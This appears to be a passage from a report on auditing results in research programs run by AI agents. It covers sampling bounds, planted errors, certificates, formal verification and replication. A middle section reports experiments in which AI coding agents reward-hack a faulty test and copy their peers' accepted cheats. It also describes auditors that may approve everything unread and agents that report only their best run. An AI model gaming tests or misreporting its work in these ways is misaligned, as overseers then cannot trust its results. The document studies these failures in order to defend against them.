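A clean sample may also mean that the auditors didn't look hard enough. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to reviewing the harms of medical treatments, recommends asking how thorough the detection methods were whenever a study reports no harm. Veterinary researchers face the same question when they try to show that a country's cattle are free of a disease. *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches* (Meletis, Conrady and colleagues, 2024) describes this task as "quantifying the evidence of absence from the absence of evidence". Its formula multiplies p by the catch rate c, so the chance of finding at least one error is 1 − (1 − pc)^n, and the rule of three becomes 3/(cn).

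| Catch rate | Bound from 300 clean audits | Clean audits needed for a 1% bound |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.0% | 300 |
| 70% | 1.4% | about 430 |
| 50% | 2.0% | 600 |
| 10% | 10% | 3,000 |

If auditors can't detect a certain kind of error, no number of clean audits can show that it's rare. PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the sampling standard for auditors of US public companies, warns that an auditor can examine every transaction and still miss a serious misstatement. For example, asking customers to confirm the debts in a company's books won't reveal debts the company left out. To find unrecorded sales, the auditor has to sample from another source, such as shipping documents. Likewise, to catch agents that report only the best of many attempts, a research program would have to sample from a log of every run the agents started.

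A program can measure its catch rate by secretly adding results known to be wrong to the auditors' queue. If the auditors flag 28 of 40 planted errors, the catch rate is about 70%, though with a sample this small it could easily be between 55% and 82%. If the catch rate is 55%, the bound from 300 clean audits rises to 1.8%.

The measurement applies only to errors that resemble the planted ones. A flipped sign or a few wrong labels are easy to plant, but a plausible metric that measures the wrong thing is much harder to invent. Real mistakes that the program discovered late would probably be better errors to plant. The program also has to keep planted errors out of its shared records, or other agents may build on them.

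### The verifier's dilemma

Planted errors also give auditors a reason to keep looking. In *Demystifying Incentives in the Consensus Computer* (2015), Luu, Teutsch and colleagues studied blockchains, shared ledgers whose participants, called miners, are supposed to check one another's transactions. Miners aren't paid specifically for checking, so when the checks take a lot of computing, a self-interested miner does better to accept the others' work without looking. Luu and colleagues called this choice the verifier's dilemma.

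An auditor can face the same choice. Suppose a thorough audit takes five hours and the auditor earns 100 hours' pay for each error found. If 10% of results are wrong, the auditor earns ten hours' pay per audit on average, which is worth the effort. If agents improve until only 1% are wrong, the average falls to one hour's pay, and a self-interested auditor will approve everything unread.

*Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024), which concerns checks on how a machine-learning model was trained, states the problem as a theorem. If checkers report only "Success" or "Fail", no reward scheme has a pure-strategy equilibrium in which the producer and all the checkers are honest. (In a pure-strategy equilibrium, everyone follows a fixed strategy and nobody can gain by changing theirs alone.) If the producer is certain to be honest, "Success" is always the right report, and a checker can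 give it without doing any work. Adding more checkers doesn't solve the problem, according to *Flow* (2019), a blockchain design, because checkers have an incentive to skip the work even when nobody is colluding.

Planting errors in the queue means that reporting "Success" is sometimes wrong, however good the agents are. If a fifth of the queue is planted and auditors earn the same reward for finding a plant as for finding a real error, a five-hour audit earns at least 20 hours' pay on average. This works only if auditors can't tell the plants from ordinary results.

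Training could teach AI auditors the same habit, even though they don't work for wages. If 1% of results are wrong, a model that approves everything is right 99% of the time, but this falls to 79% if planted errors make up a fifth of the queue. It is less clear how much the verifier's dilemma matters in practice. *Data-Driven Model-Based Analysis of the Ethereum Verifier's Dilemma* (2020) found that its effect on Ethereum, a large blockchain, was small at the time but would grow as blocks of transactions became larger.

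### Giving important results a better chance

Random audits are poor at finding one particular error. Suppose a program has 1,000 results, and one of them is a dataset that the other 999 rely on. If the program audits 10% of its results at random, it has only a 10% chance of checking that dataset. It will also miss most ordinary errors. If 20 results are wrong, the audit checks two of them on average and leaves the other 18 in use.

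Financial auditors deal with this by sampling in proportion to what is at stake. *How Does Monetary Unit Sampling Work?* (2016) explains that the method treats every dollar as a separate unit, so a $40 transaction has 40 chances of selection. If a company's customers owe it $300,000 and the auditor wants a sample of 96, the auditor can pick a random starting point and take every 3,125th dollar. Any debt of $3,125 or more is then certain to be in the sample. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board also tells auditors to examine an item without sampling if an error in it could be serious on its own.

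A research program can set each result's stake to the number of results that an error in it would affect, again including the result itself. The shared dataset then has a stake of 1,000, and each of the other results has a stake of 1. With 100 audits, the dataset is certain to be selected, so the program might as well check it first and draw the other 99 audits from the remaining 999 results. Each of those results' chance of an audit falls only from 10% to 9.9%.

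When the program estimates its error rate, it has to correct for the unequal chances of selection. Suppose it has 100 datasets with a stake of 10 each and 900 ablations with a stake of 1 each, for a total stake of 1,900. With 95 audits, it selects one unit of stake in every 20, so each dataset has a 50% chance of being audited and each ablation has a 5% chance. The auditors find errors in five datasets and one ablation, or 6.3% of the results they checked. The program then counts each error as one divided by its chance of selection, so the five datasets count as ten and the ablation counts as 20. This gives an estimate of about 30 wrong results out of 1,000, or 3%.

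The uncorrected 6.3% is also useful because it estimates the share of the total stake that belongs to wrong results. The corrected rate is less stable than one from an equal-chance sample of the same size. One more wrong ablation would have raised the corrected rate from 3% to 5%.

The stakes depend on the same forecasts of reuse as a ranking does, but a poor forecast does less harm in a random audit. It makes the audit less efficient but doesn't bias the estimated error rate, because each result's chance of selection is known. This holds only if every result has some chance of being selected. According to AccountingTools' *Monetary unit sampling definition*, the method usually excludes accounts with a balance of zero, so auditors test those separately. A program should likewise give every result a minimum stake, in case agents are using it without recording it.

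### When agents copy one another's cheats

Agents that read one another's work can pick up bad habits from it, so their errors may not be independent, although audit calculations often assume they are. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this with reward hacking, or earning a pass by exploiting a flaw in the grading. The 17 experiments gave each of 20,111 agents a programming problem in which one test required a wrong answer, so every correct program failed that test. The instructions prohibited code tailored to particular test inputs and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task.

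Vaid used a random audit to measure the cheating. An automatic detector flagged suspicious programs, and AI readers then examined every flagged program and a random 10% of the rest, without knowing which version of the experiment each came from.

In the team experiments, agents could read a file of their teammates' earlier programs, each labelled as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model, and other models behaved differently. Seeing one accepted cheat raised the cheating rate of the older GPT-4.1 from 9% to 86%, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 trials. However, in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) showed models a different kind of cheat.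 The earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied it in 52% to 85% of its programs, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 almost never did.

Catching a cheat did little to stop others from copying it. When Vaid added a line to the file stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance and that the cheat's author had been penalized, copying fell only from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer examined the work first and approved only one of 172 cheats. Even so, 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat also cheated. One likely reason is that a rejected cheat still contains a working method for passing a test that code can't pass without cheating. Vaid didn't test deleting the cheat from the file, which a program could easily do after a failed audit.

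Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see the latest programs of six neighbours, without labels, and one agent in each network cheated from the start. When the honest agents that Vaid had planted stayed silent, the share of cheaters on the first problem rose from 11% in the first round after the cheat to 30% three rounds later. When they posted warnings about the faulty test, the share reached 12%. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

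These rates probably overstate the danger in ordinary research, because agents could never pass without cheating and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. On a second problem in the same networks, none of 3,055 agents cheated.

### Audits when errors spread

A simple random sample can estimate the error rate even when errors aren't independent. If 30% of the results in a batch are cheats, about 30% of a large random sample will be cheats too, however they spread. But the estimate can soon be out of date. In Vaid's networks, an audit after the first round would have found a rate of about 11%, and three rounds later the true rate was almost three times as high. A program whose agents share their work therefore needs small, frequent audits more than it needs a single large one.

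Dependence also matters if auditors save time by checking several results from each of a few agents. *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* (Stevenson, 2021) explains the correction for animals in herds, which divides the sample size by a "design effect" of 1 + (b − 1)ρ. Here b is the number of animals sampled from each herd, and ρ measures how alike animals in the same herd are, from 0 to 1. If auditors check ten results from each of 30 agents and ρ is 0.2, the design effect is 2.8. The 300 audits then give as much information as about 107 independent ones, and the bound from a clean sample rises from 1% to about 2.8%.

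Audits can also slow the spread of a cheat, if the research program removes the cheats it finds. Hu and colleagues calculate a propagation factor, kθ/u, for agents that each read k earlier programs that passed. Here θ is the chance that an agent copies a cheat when exactly one of the k programs contains one, and u is its chance of passing without any cheats to copy. While cheats are rare, they spread if the factor is above 1 and die out if it is below 1. With k = 5, θ = 10% and u = 40%, the factor is 1.25. Auditing 10% of programs before other agents read them, with a 70% catch rate, removes 7% of the cheats and lowers the factor to 1.16, so cheating still spreads. The research program would have to audit at least 29% of programs to bring the factor below 1.

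Once an audit finds a cheat, targeted checks are a better way to find more than random ones. The PCAOB expects auditors who discover fraud to consider its implications more broadly than those of an honest error. A research program can use its access logs to find every agent that read the cheat and check their work next. At the rates in Vaid's networks, six agents with a cheating neighbour would include two or three cheaters on average, while six agents without one would usually include none. The program should leave these follow-up checks out when it estimates its error rate, because it chose that work for being likely to fail.

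## The case for requiring results that are cheap to check

Random audits leave most results unchecked because a single check can take hours. A program could instead require any agent that wants others to use its result to supply a certificate that can be checked quickly. The program could then check almost every result, and it would hold back any result whose certificate is missing or fails.

Under Deming's rule, a very quick check is almost always worth doing. Suppose a check takes one second and catches every error, and an undetected error takes 20 hours to repair. Twenty hours is 72,000 seconds, so the check is worthwhile if more than one result in 72,000 is wrong.

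The program also doesn't have to trust the agent that did the work. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that this makes language models well suited to writing formal proofs. If a model invents a step, the proof checker rejects the proof and the model has to try again.

### Answers that come with a certificate

*An Introduction to Certifying Algorithms* (Alkassar, Böhme and colleagues, 2011) describes programs that take an input x and always return a certificate, or "witness", w along with the answer y. A separate, much simpler program, the checker, reads all three and accepts only if w proves that y is correct for x. Mehlhorn, in *Certifying Algorithms*, sets three requirements: a valid witness must exist exactly when the answer is correct, there must be an elementary proof that a valid witness guarantees a correct answer, and it must be trivial to decide whether a witness is valid.

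Suppose a program reports that the greatest common divisor of 2,021 and 1,763 is 43. Two divisions confirm that 43 divides both numbers, but not that it is the largest number that does. To certify that, the program can keep track of the steps in Euclid's algorithm, which repeatedly divides and keeps the remainder:

- 2,021 = 1 × 1,763 + 258
- 1,763 = 6 × 258 + 215
- 258 = 1 × 215 + 43
- 215 = 5 × 43

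Working back through these steps gives 43 = 7 × 2,021 − 8 × 1,763. The coefficients 7 and −8, called Bézout coefficients, are the certificate. Any number that divides both 2,021 and 1,763 also divides the right-hand side, so it divides 43 and can't be larger. A faulty program that reported 1 could not produce matching coefficients, because any integer coefficients would make the right-hand side a multiple of 43.

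Some questions need one kind of certificate for "yes" and another for "no". Suppose a program must decide whether the points of a network can be coloured red and blue so that no link joins two points of the same colour. If the answer is yes, the certificate is the colouring, and the checker looks at each link once. If the answer is no, the certificate is a cycle with an odd number of links, because the colours would have to alternate around the cycle and cannot.

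For example, take five points with the links A–B, A–C, B–D, C–E and D–E. The program colours A red, so B and C must be blue, and D and E must be red. But D and E share a link, so the colouring fails. The program traces both points back to A and returns the cycle A–B–D–E–C–A. The checker confirms that each link exists and that there are five. Without the link D–E, the program would have returned the colouring instead. According to Mehlhorn, the standard algorithm needs only a simple modification to produce these certificates.

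### Matrix products and logic formulas

A checker can verify the product of two matrices without any certificate. Multiplying two n × n matrices A and B by the schoolbook method takes n³ multiplications, but in 1977 Rūsiņš Freivalds published a way to check a claimed product C with about 3n². The checker picks a random list r of n zeros and ones, multiplies B by r, multiplies A by the result, and compares this with C times r. If C is correct, the two results are always equal.

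If C is wrong, A(Br) and Cr differ at least half of the time. Let D = AB − C. Since C is wrong, D has a non-zero entry, say in row i and column j. The checker misses the error only if every entry of Dr is zero. Entry i of Dr is that non-zero entry times r_j, plus terms that don't involve r_j. Whatever those terms add up to, at most one of the two possible values of r_j makes entry i zero, so the chance of a miss is at most ½.

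Repeating the check with k independent lists reduces the chance of a miss to at most 1/2^k, which is less than one in a million for 20 lists. For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, 20 rounds take about 60 million multiplications, while computing the product by the schoolbook method takes a billion. The checker has to pick the lists after the agent submits C, because an agent that knew them in advance could design a wrong answer that passes. Machine learning computations consist largely of matrix products, so this check could be useful in research. It would have to tolerate small rounding differences.

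For logic formulas like those in 3-SAT, "yes" is again easier to certify than "no". Any choice of true and false values that satisfies every condition certifies a "yes". To certify a "no", the solver can write a proof log, which is a list of new conditions that ends in a contradiction. Each new condition follows from earlier ones by a simple rule. For example, among the four conditions "x or y", "x or not y", "not x or y" and "not x or not y", the first two imply x and the last two imply not x, so no choice satisfies all four.

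Proof logs can be very long, even though each step is easy to check. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used a solver to show that however the numbers from 1 to 7,825 are split into two groups, at least one group contains numbers a, b and c with a² + b² = c². Their proof took up about 200 terabytes. A program that requires certificates should therefore also limit how long they take to check.

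### How mathematicians checked the Riemann proof in a day

Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis is the largest test so far of this policy in mathematics. It came with no conventional paper, as Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, points out. Mathematicians had only a four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean code in 175,187 files. Nobody could have read all that in the day that the Lean and Mathlib communities took to certify it. They used four criteria that the Xena Project, a blog about formal mathematics, had published eight days before the proof appeared:

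1. The formal statement says what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. Experts in Lean and number theory had already vetted Mathlib's version.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof file.
3. The code proves that statement and not a similar one. Volunteers put the statement in a separate file that used only Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's code matched it exactly.
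4. The proof is valid. Lean's own checker and several others, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted it.

The volunteers also guarded against faults in the checkers. Two of the checkers, con-leche and con-ron, come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false theorem, provided standard set theory is sound. The checkers read an exported file that contained only the proof, so malicious code hidden in the original files could not interfere with the checking.

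Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reported that the independent checker nanoda took 28 minutes on 80 processor threads, and that con-leche took 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64. Con-leche checked 1,468,418 definitions and theorems, an average of about 8.5 milliseconds of thread time each. At that rate, a research program has no reason to ration checks by reuse or depth.

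A few checks ended without a verdict. An older version of con-leche stopped because it didn't support one kind of definition in the proof, and another checker ran out of permitted steps on five files until Sutherland raised the limit. A research program should record such results as unchecked, rather than as accepted or rejected.

Nobody had to judge the intermediate lemmas one by one, because a false lemma's proof would have failed, along with everything that relied on it. People needed to trust only the statement and the checkers. Five days later, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a rewritten proof of about 76,000 lines. Rubinstein reports that its theorem statements were identical to the originals and that six checkers accepted it after a five-hour run. Anyone who had used the theorem could switch to the new proof without reading either proof.

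Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis is one line long. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) described it well over a year before the proof, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit Alpöge's argument.

The release also included its own statements about Dirichlet characters, which had not had the same scrutiny. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* goes through them clause by clause, since no machine can check that they mean what mathematicians intend. Two of them need a strict inequality to exclude genuine zeros with real part 0, and would be false without it. Omitting it would be a fairly safe mistake, because a sound checker won't accept a proof of a false statement. A statement that is too weak is more dangerous, because an agent can prove it and the checker will accept the proof.

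A certificate also doesn't explain why a result is true. In September 2026, Claude produced a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, with 29,500 intermediate theorems, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026). The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that Kevin Buzzard, who leads a separate effort to formalize the theorem, compiled Claude's proof himself but thought it revealed nothing about mathematics. An agent can use a theorem without an explanation of why it is true, but needs one to adapt the method to a new problem.

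### What the software proofs cover

Programmers can use the same approach to prove that code has some property, which is closer to what most research programs do. In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, a formal verification company, announced proofs about 123 open-source software libraries. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) explains that formal verification has historically taken experts years, which made it impractical for most real projects. The Anthropic and Theorem project took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

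The libraries already had fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of generated inputs and watch for crashes, but these tests can try only some inputs. Claude proved that, for 239 of these test programs, no input under 64 MB causes a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a condition that the programmer wrote into the code). The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*), an average of about 1.5 million per library. Rocq, a proof checker similar to Lean, checked them.

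The proofs cover only single-threaded programs compiled for RISC-V, a family of computer chips, and rely on a mathematical model of the chip and of Linux. Code the test programs never reach could still crash. Claude also patched some bugs, so in those cases the proof applies to the patched code and not to the copies people had already installed.

Even within these limits, a library can give wrong answers without crashing. A function that swaps the day and month in every date might still be proven never to crash. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) notes that such faults, called logic bugs, rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. A research metric that runs without errors but measures the wrong thing has the same kind of fault.

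People still have to take some things on trust when a machine checks a proof. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes how AI agents verified xv6, a small operating system kernel. The project's developers did not have to read the 1.6 million lines of proof, because the proof assistant Rocq checked them, but they did have to trust Rocq and their model of the hardware. The work exposed 11 bugs in the kernel. It also exposed one in the existing chip model that the project used, so the trusted parts can be wrong too.

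People can concentrate their reading on the parts that a proof takes on trust. In Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues' *AlphaProof Code* (2026), agents at Google DeepMind wrote 6.5 million lines of proof about the security of the messaging app Signal. The proofs rely on about 26,000 lines of trusted specifications and chip behaviour, which is only 0.4% of their length but still a lot to read carefully. Shlyakhtun, Gryzlov and colleagues' *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (2026) describes a similar division of work for part of a data-compression library. Agents built the proofs over 1,595 sessions, while humans kept authority over the models and specifications.

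Writing the certificates also takes resources. The xv6 proof has about 240 lines for each line of the kernel. If the agents that produce results and the agents that check them share a budget, moving work from the checker to the producer doesn't necessarily save anything. Requiring certificates is most attractive when they take almost no extra work to produce, as with the greatest common divisor, or when human attention is much scarcer than computing.

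### Proving the wrong claim

A certificate shows that the stated claim is true, but that claim may not be the one that matters. In *Automation and Validation*, Cook considers this problem much more likely than a bug in the proof checker. Cook looked into collision-avoidance software for Amazon's drones and found that the formally verified software relied on unrealistic assumptions, such as two aircraft flying at exactly constant speed and exactly the same altitude.

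AI-written proofs can establish even less. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) tested an existing method for writing programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in proof checker. When Claude Opus 4.7 used the method on a set of simple programming problems, Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs. Only 5.3% of the accepted programs stated any property that the output had to satisfy, and 1.9% linked that property to a definition in a separate specification. For most of the programs that stated no such property, Dafny had confirmed little more than that the program was well formed and would finish.

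The 1.9% figure may overstate the problem, because a program can state a useful property without referring to a separate specification. The 5.3% figure doesn't have that weakness. Vempaty and colleagues note that the method's example prompt contained no such properties, so Claude was copying the format it had seen. The main fault was treating "Dafny accepted it" as a measure of correctness.

Requiring a specification helps, but agents can write weak ones. Suppose a program should return the largest number in a list, but its specification requires only that the answer is not negative. A program that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 satisfies the specification, although the correct answer is 7. In Vempaty and colleagues' own system, every accepted program had to refer to a specification, yet 11.5% of accepted programs failed hidden tests on one set of problems and 14.8% on another.

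One remedy is to test the specification on answers known to be wrong. If the specification for the largest number accepts 0 in the example above, it is too weak. This test has the same limitation as planting errors in an auditor's queue.

Keles (2026) suggests in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that people stop calling software "formally verified" and name the exact property they have proved. A research program could do the same in its dependency graph, recording that a piece of code "doesn't crash on inputs under 64 MB" rather than marking it as verified. An agent that needed correct output would then see that nobody had checked for it.

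People then have to read the claims, which takes time if each result makes a different one. Theorem's *lf-lean* describes a way to reduce this work by writing one generator that produces the specifications for a class of tasks, in this case translating code from Rocq to Lean. The amount of human oversight then stays constant however many translations the agents produce. This works well when thousands of results have the same form, but a program that invents a new metric each week would need a new specification each time.

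### What could certify an experiment

An agent can supply evidence that makes parts of an empirical finding quick to check, although no certificate can prove the finding the way Bézout coefficients prove a greatest common divisor. For example, the agent can publish a file's hash, a short code computed from the file. With a good hash function, nobody can feasibly find a second file with the same code, so the agent can't later swap the file without anyone noticing.

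| Evidence from the agent | What a checker can confirm | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Code, data and random seed | The code produces the reported number | The code may have a bug or use a weak baseline |
| Hash of the analysis plan, published in advance | The agent didn't change the plan after seeing the results | The plan may be bad, or one of many |
| Copies of a model saved during training | The sampled parts of the run followed the stated method | Other parts of the run, or the training data |
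| Predictions on hidden test cases | How accurate the predictions are on those cases | The hidden labels may be wrong or the cases unrepresentative |

A seed alone doesn't make a result quick to check, because rerunning a whole experiment usually takes as long as the original did. For a training run, the agent can save 1,000 copies of the model at regular intervals and publish their hashes. The checker then picks 20 intervals at random, retrains from the saved copy at the start of each, and sees whether the result matches the next copy. This takes about 2% of the original computation. The checker would have an 88% chance of catching an agent that faked 10% of the intervals, but only a 2% chance if the agent tampered with a single interval, which may be enough to slip in bad data. Rounding can also differ between chips, so the checker may have to accept a close match, which leaves room for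 small changes.

For most experiments, hidden test cases are probably the closest thing to a certificate that can be checked quickly. Suppose an agent claims that its classifier detects misleading answers 90% of the time. Another part of the program keeps the labels for 1,000 conversations secret, and the agent submits a prediction for each. Scoring the predictions takes less than a second, and if 900 are right, the 95% confidence interval for the classifier's accuracy on similar conversations is about 88% to 92%. The program has to limit the number of attempts, because if the agent submitted 20 equally good classifiers with independent errors and reported only the best, the reported accuracy would be about 1.8 percentage points too high on average.

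In the running example, certificates help most with ablation X, which takes only an hour to check even without one. For dataset D, a checker can confirm in seconds that the file is unchanged, but someone still has to judge whether the labels are right. For metric M, researchers could train models to mislead users in known ways and test whether M detects it. If it does, M is certified for those models, but it may not work on models that learned to mislead in some other way.

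A program that accepted only certified results would therefore either do without M or accept a certificate for a narrower claim. It would also give agents a reason to choose questions that are easy to certify over more important ones. A more moderate policy requires a certificate wherever one is practical and uses the time saved for results that still need a long check, such as M.

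## The case for letting later use expose errors

Under this policy, the program sets aside no time for checking a result such as metric M. Agents use the result, and if it is wrong, something they build on it should eventually fail.

The argument for letting later use expose errors rests on how few results are used again. *Low replicability can support robust and efficient science* (Lewandowsky and Oberauer, 2020) found that nearly 40% of psychology articles received five or fewer citations within three years, and only 1.3% received more than 50. Checking the rarely cited articles for errors would mostly be of little benefit, because few people would rely on them anyway. According to *A Social Psychological Model of Scientific Practices*, a wrong finding is unimportant if everyone ignores it but can misdirect a great deal of research if it becomes received wisdom, as the mistaken claims about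 stress and ulcers did.

Many scientists already let later use expose errors. *Self-correction in science* (Peterson and Panofsky, 2021) reports interviews with 60 reviewing editors of the journal *Science*. The editors rarely repeated a study just to check it, but they did repeat results they wanted to build on. "We'd never replicate it for the purpose of replicating it," a biochemist said. An economist described important discoveries as platforms and said that others learn whether a platform is sound by building on it.

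### A simulated scientific community

Lewandowsky and Oberauer used a simulation to compare two ways of deciding what to replicate. The possible experiments form a 10 × 10 grid, and each square has a 9% chance of containing a real effect. Researchers run 100 experiments on squares picked at random. An experiment detects a real effect 80% of the time and gives a false positive 5% of the time when there is no effect, so on average they get about 7.2 true positives and 4.6 false ones.

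If the researchers replicate before publishing, they repeat only the experiments that gave positive results, about 12 of the 100, and publish the results that hold up. If they publish first, the community replicates only the results it finds interesting. The simulation gives each result a citation count, drawn at random from the real distribution in psychology, and the community mostly replicates the results in the top 10% by citations.

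Both approaches yielded the same number of real, interesting effects, because interesting results were replicated either way. But replicating first took about ten more experiments, around 10% of the total effort, on results that interested nobody.

The gap was wider when a theory guided the search. With a perfect theory, researchers looked only in the 4 × 4 area that contained all the real effects. Nearly half of their experiments gave positive results, and replicating all of those results before publication took nearly 40% more experiments. When good evidence that an effect was absent also counted as a finding, the gap grew to 50% or more.

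*Solving the replication crisis by replicating less*, Lewandowsky's summary of the work, traces this advantage to the assumption that people find some results more interesting than others. If every result were equally interesting, the community would replicate everything under both approaches. The advantage also depends on publishing first not creating too much extra reviewing. Lewandowsky and Oberauer estimated the extra reviewing at 188 hours for about 12 papers, which they thought was less time than ten psychology experiments would take. This comparison may not hold for agents, which can rerun some experiments faster than a person can read about them.

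*Robust Science with Low Replicability?* (2020), a critical reply, objects that the simulated researchers run large enough studies and analyse them honestly, which are the conditions under which replication matters least. Lewandowsky and Oberauer also tried smaller studies and a false positive rate of 20%, and publishing first still took fewer experiments. But the critic has a point, because at a 20% rate about 72% of the first-round positives are false, against 39% in the main simulation, so anyone who builds on one before it is replicated is probably building on an error. Real social science isn't obviously safer than the main simulation. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), replications supported only 55% of 274 published claims.

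The simulation counts experiments and replications, but it also leaves out the effort wasted when later work builds on a false positive. Suppose a replication takes as much effort as one experiment and always gives the right answer. If a positive result has a 39% chance of being false, replicating it before use saves effort on average when an error would ruin three or more later experiments. Lewandowsky and Oberauer seem to recognize the danger, since they propose publishing unreplicated findings provisionally, with an embargo of perhaps a year on citing them.

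Their result therefore supports checking a finding only when someone wants to use it. A program can skip even that check only if it has some assurance that the later work would fail if the finding were wrong.

### When use is a real test

Von Hippel's *When Does Science Self-Correct?* describes how Wilhelm Ostwald announced in 1900 that he had made ammonia from nitrogen in the air, and offered the process to BASF for a million marks. BASF asked a junior chemist, Carl Bosch, to repeat it, and he got a few drops at best. Bosch worked out that the nitrogen was coming from a contaminant in the iron catalyst, and BASF turned Ostwald down. The company needed large amounts of ammonia, so it could not have used the process for long without noticing the mistake.

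After the First World War, Fritz Haber tried to extract gold from seawater, relying on an 1878 article that put the concentration at 65 micrograms per litre. His laboratory found several ways to extract gold, one of which would have been profitable at that concentration. His backers fitted out a laboratory on an ocean liner, and in 1923 Haber discovered at sea that the true concentration was more than 10,000 times lower. His years of apparently successful work had not tested the figure, because a method of extracting gold can work whether or not the sea contains enough gold to make it profitable.

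Bayes' rule shows how much a later success should raise confidence in an input. It multiplies the odds that the input is right by a ratio:

new odds = old odds × (chance of success if the input is right) / (chance of success if it is wrong)

Suppose dataset D has a 90% chance of being right, or odds of 9 to 1, and an experiment that uses D succeeds 80% of the time if D is right and 5% of the time if D is wrong. Success is then 16 times as likely if D is right, so a success raises the odds to 144 to 1, or 99.3%. If the experiment would succeed 70% of the time even with a faulty D, success is only 1.14 times as likely if D is right, and it raises confidence from 90% to 91%.

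| Chance of success if D is right | Chance of success if D is wrong | Confidence in D after a success | Confidence in D after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5% | 99.3% | 65% |
| 80% | 40% | 95% | 75% |
| 80% | 70% | 91% | 86% |

Even in the top row, D is more likely right than wrong after a failure, because the experiment may have failed for some other reason. Someone still has to find the cause, as Bosch did.

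The program also can't multiply the odds by a separate ratio for each of 20 successes if a single fault in D could explain them all. For example, D's labels might make every honesty-training method look good.

Peterson and Panofsky found that the strength of the evidence from later use varies by field. When scientists repeat a result in order to use it, their aim is to get it working, so they are willing to substitute a different reagent or copy only the part they need. This is still a good test of the original result in fields where procedures are standardized and outcomes are clear. In other fields, a failure may only mean that the new version was too different, and a success may be due more to the changes than to the original.

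### How false claims become accepted

Even good tests can mislead a community that sees mainly positive results. *Publication bias and the canonization of false facts* (Nissen, Magidson and colleagues, 2016) models a community that tests one claim repeatedly. Researchers publish every positive result but only some of the negative ones. Readers update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, without allowing for the unpublished results, until they are confident enough to reject the claim or accept it as fact ("canonization").

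Suppose a claim is false, tests give false positives 5% of the time, and they miss real effects 40% of the time. Each published positive multiplies the odds that readers give the claim by 0.60/0.05, or 12. Each published negative multiplies them by 0.40/0.95, or about 0.42. In 100 tests, about five will be positive and 95 negative. If researchers publish all the positives but only a tenth of the negatives, readers see five positives and 9.5 negatives on average, and the odds rise by a factor of about 67. If researchers publish a fifth of the negatives instead, the odds fall by a factor of about 55.

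Nissen and colleagues found the same kind of threshold in their full model. With these error rates and strict standards of evidence, a false claim usually became accepted unless negative results were at least 20% as likely to be published as positive ones. Demanding more evidence didn't solve the problem, because when published results favor a false claim, reading more of them makes readers more confident in it. They cite a review of antidepressant trials in which 37 of 38 positive trials were published as positive, but only three of 24 negative trials were published as negative.

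In Nissen and colleagues' model, true claims almost always became accepted, and fewer false ones did when negative results became easier to publish as a claim gained support. The model treats each claim as independent of the others, so it leaves out the mechanism that defenders of this policy rely on. Nissen and colleagues expect that, in practice, inconsistencies between a false "fact" and other results would accumulate until the field had to reconsider it. They don't estimate how long that would take.

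When a scientist fails to get a published method working and quietly moves on, nobody else learns of the failure. An automated program has an advantage because it can log every attempt to use a result, including the abandoned ones, and show the log to the next agent that wants to use it.

### Do researchers stop using findings that fail?

Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021), in *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, examined 80 papers from three large replication projects in psychology, economics and general science. Papers that failed to replicate had received 153 more citations on average than those that replicated, a gap of about 16 a year. The gap persisted after the failed replications appeared, and only 12% of later citations to the failed papers acknowledged the failure.

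This is a problem for the simulation, which assumes that how interesting a finding is has no bearing on whether it is true. If interesting findings are more likely to be false, people will tend to build on the wrong ones. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that reviewers apply lower standards to exciting results. Experts betting on the replications had predicted fairly well which papers would fail, so asking experts for forecasts before a result is used might catch some errors without a full check.

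Later studies disagree about what happens after a failure:

- Clark, Connor and Isch (2023), in *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, followed 228 papers that failed to replicate and compared each with its own earlier citation trend. Citations were about 14% lower than expected after the failure, and the decline grew over time.
- Coupé and Reed (2022), in *Do Negative Replications Affect Citations?*, matched replicated economics papers with others that had nearly identical citation histories, and found no penalty for a negative replication.
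- *Bayesian estimation reveals that reproducible models in Systems Biology get more citations* reports that, from 2013 to 2020, reproducible models received 3.4 more citations on average than the others.

The systems biology result may differ because other researchers can run a published model and notice if it doesn't work. The statistics blog post *nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (2024) cautions that one replication isn't enough to label a paper "replicable" or "nonreplicable", which applies to all such comparisons.

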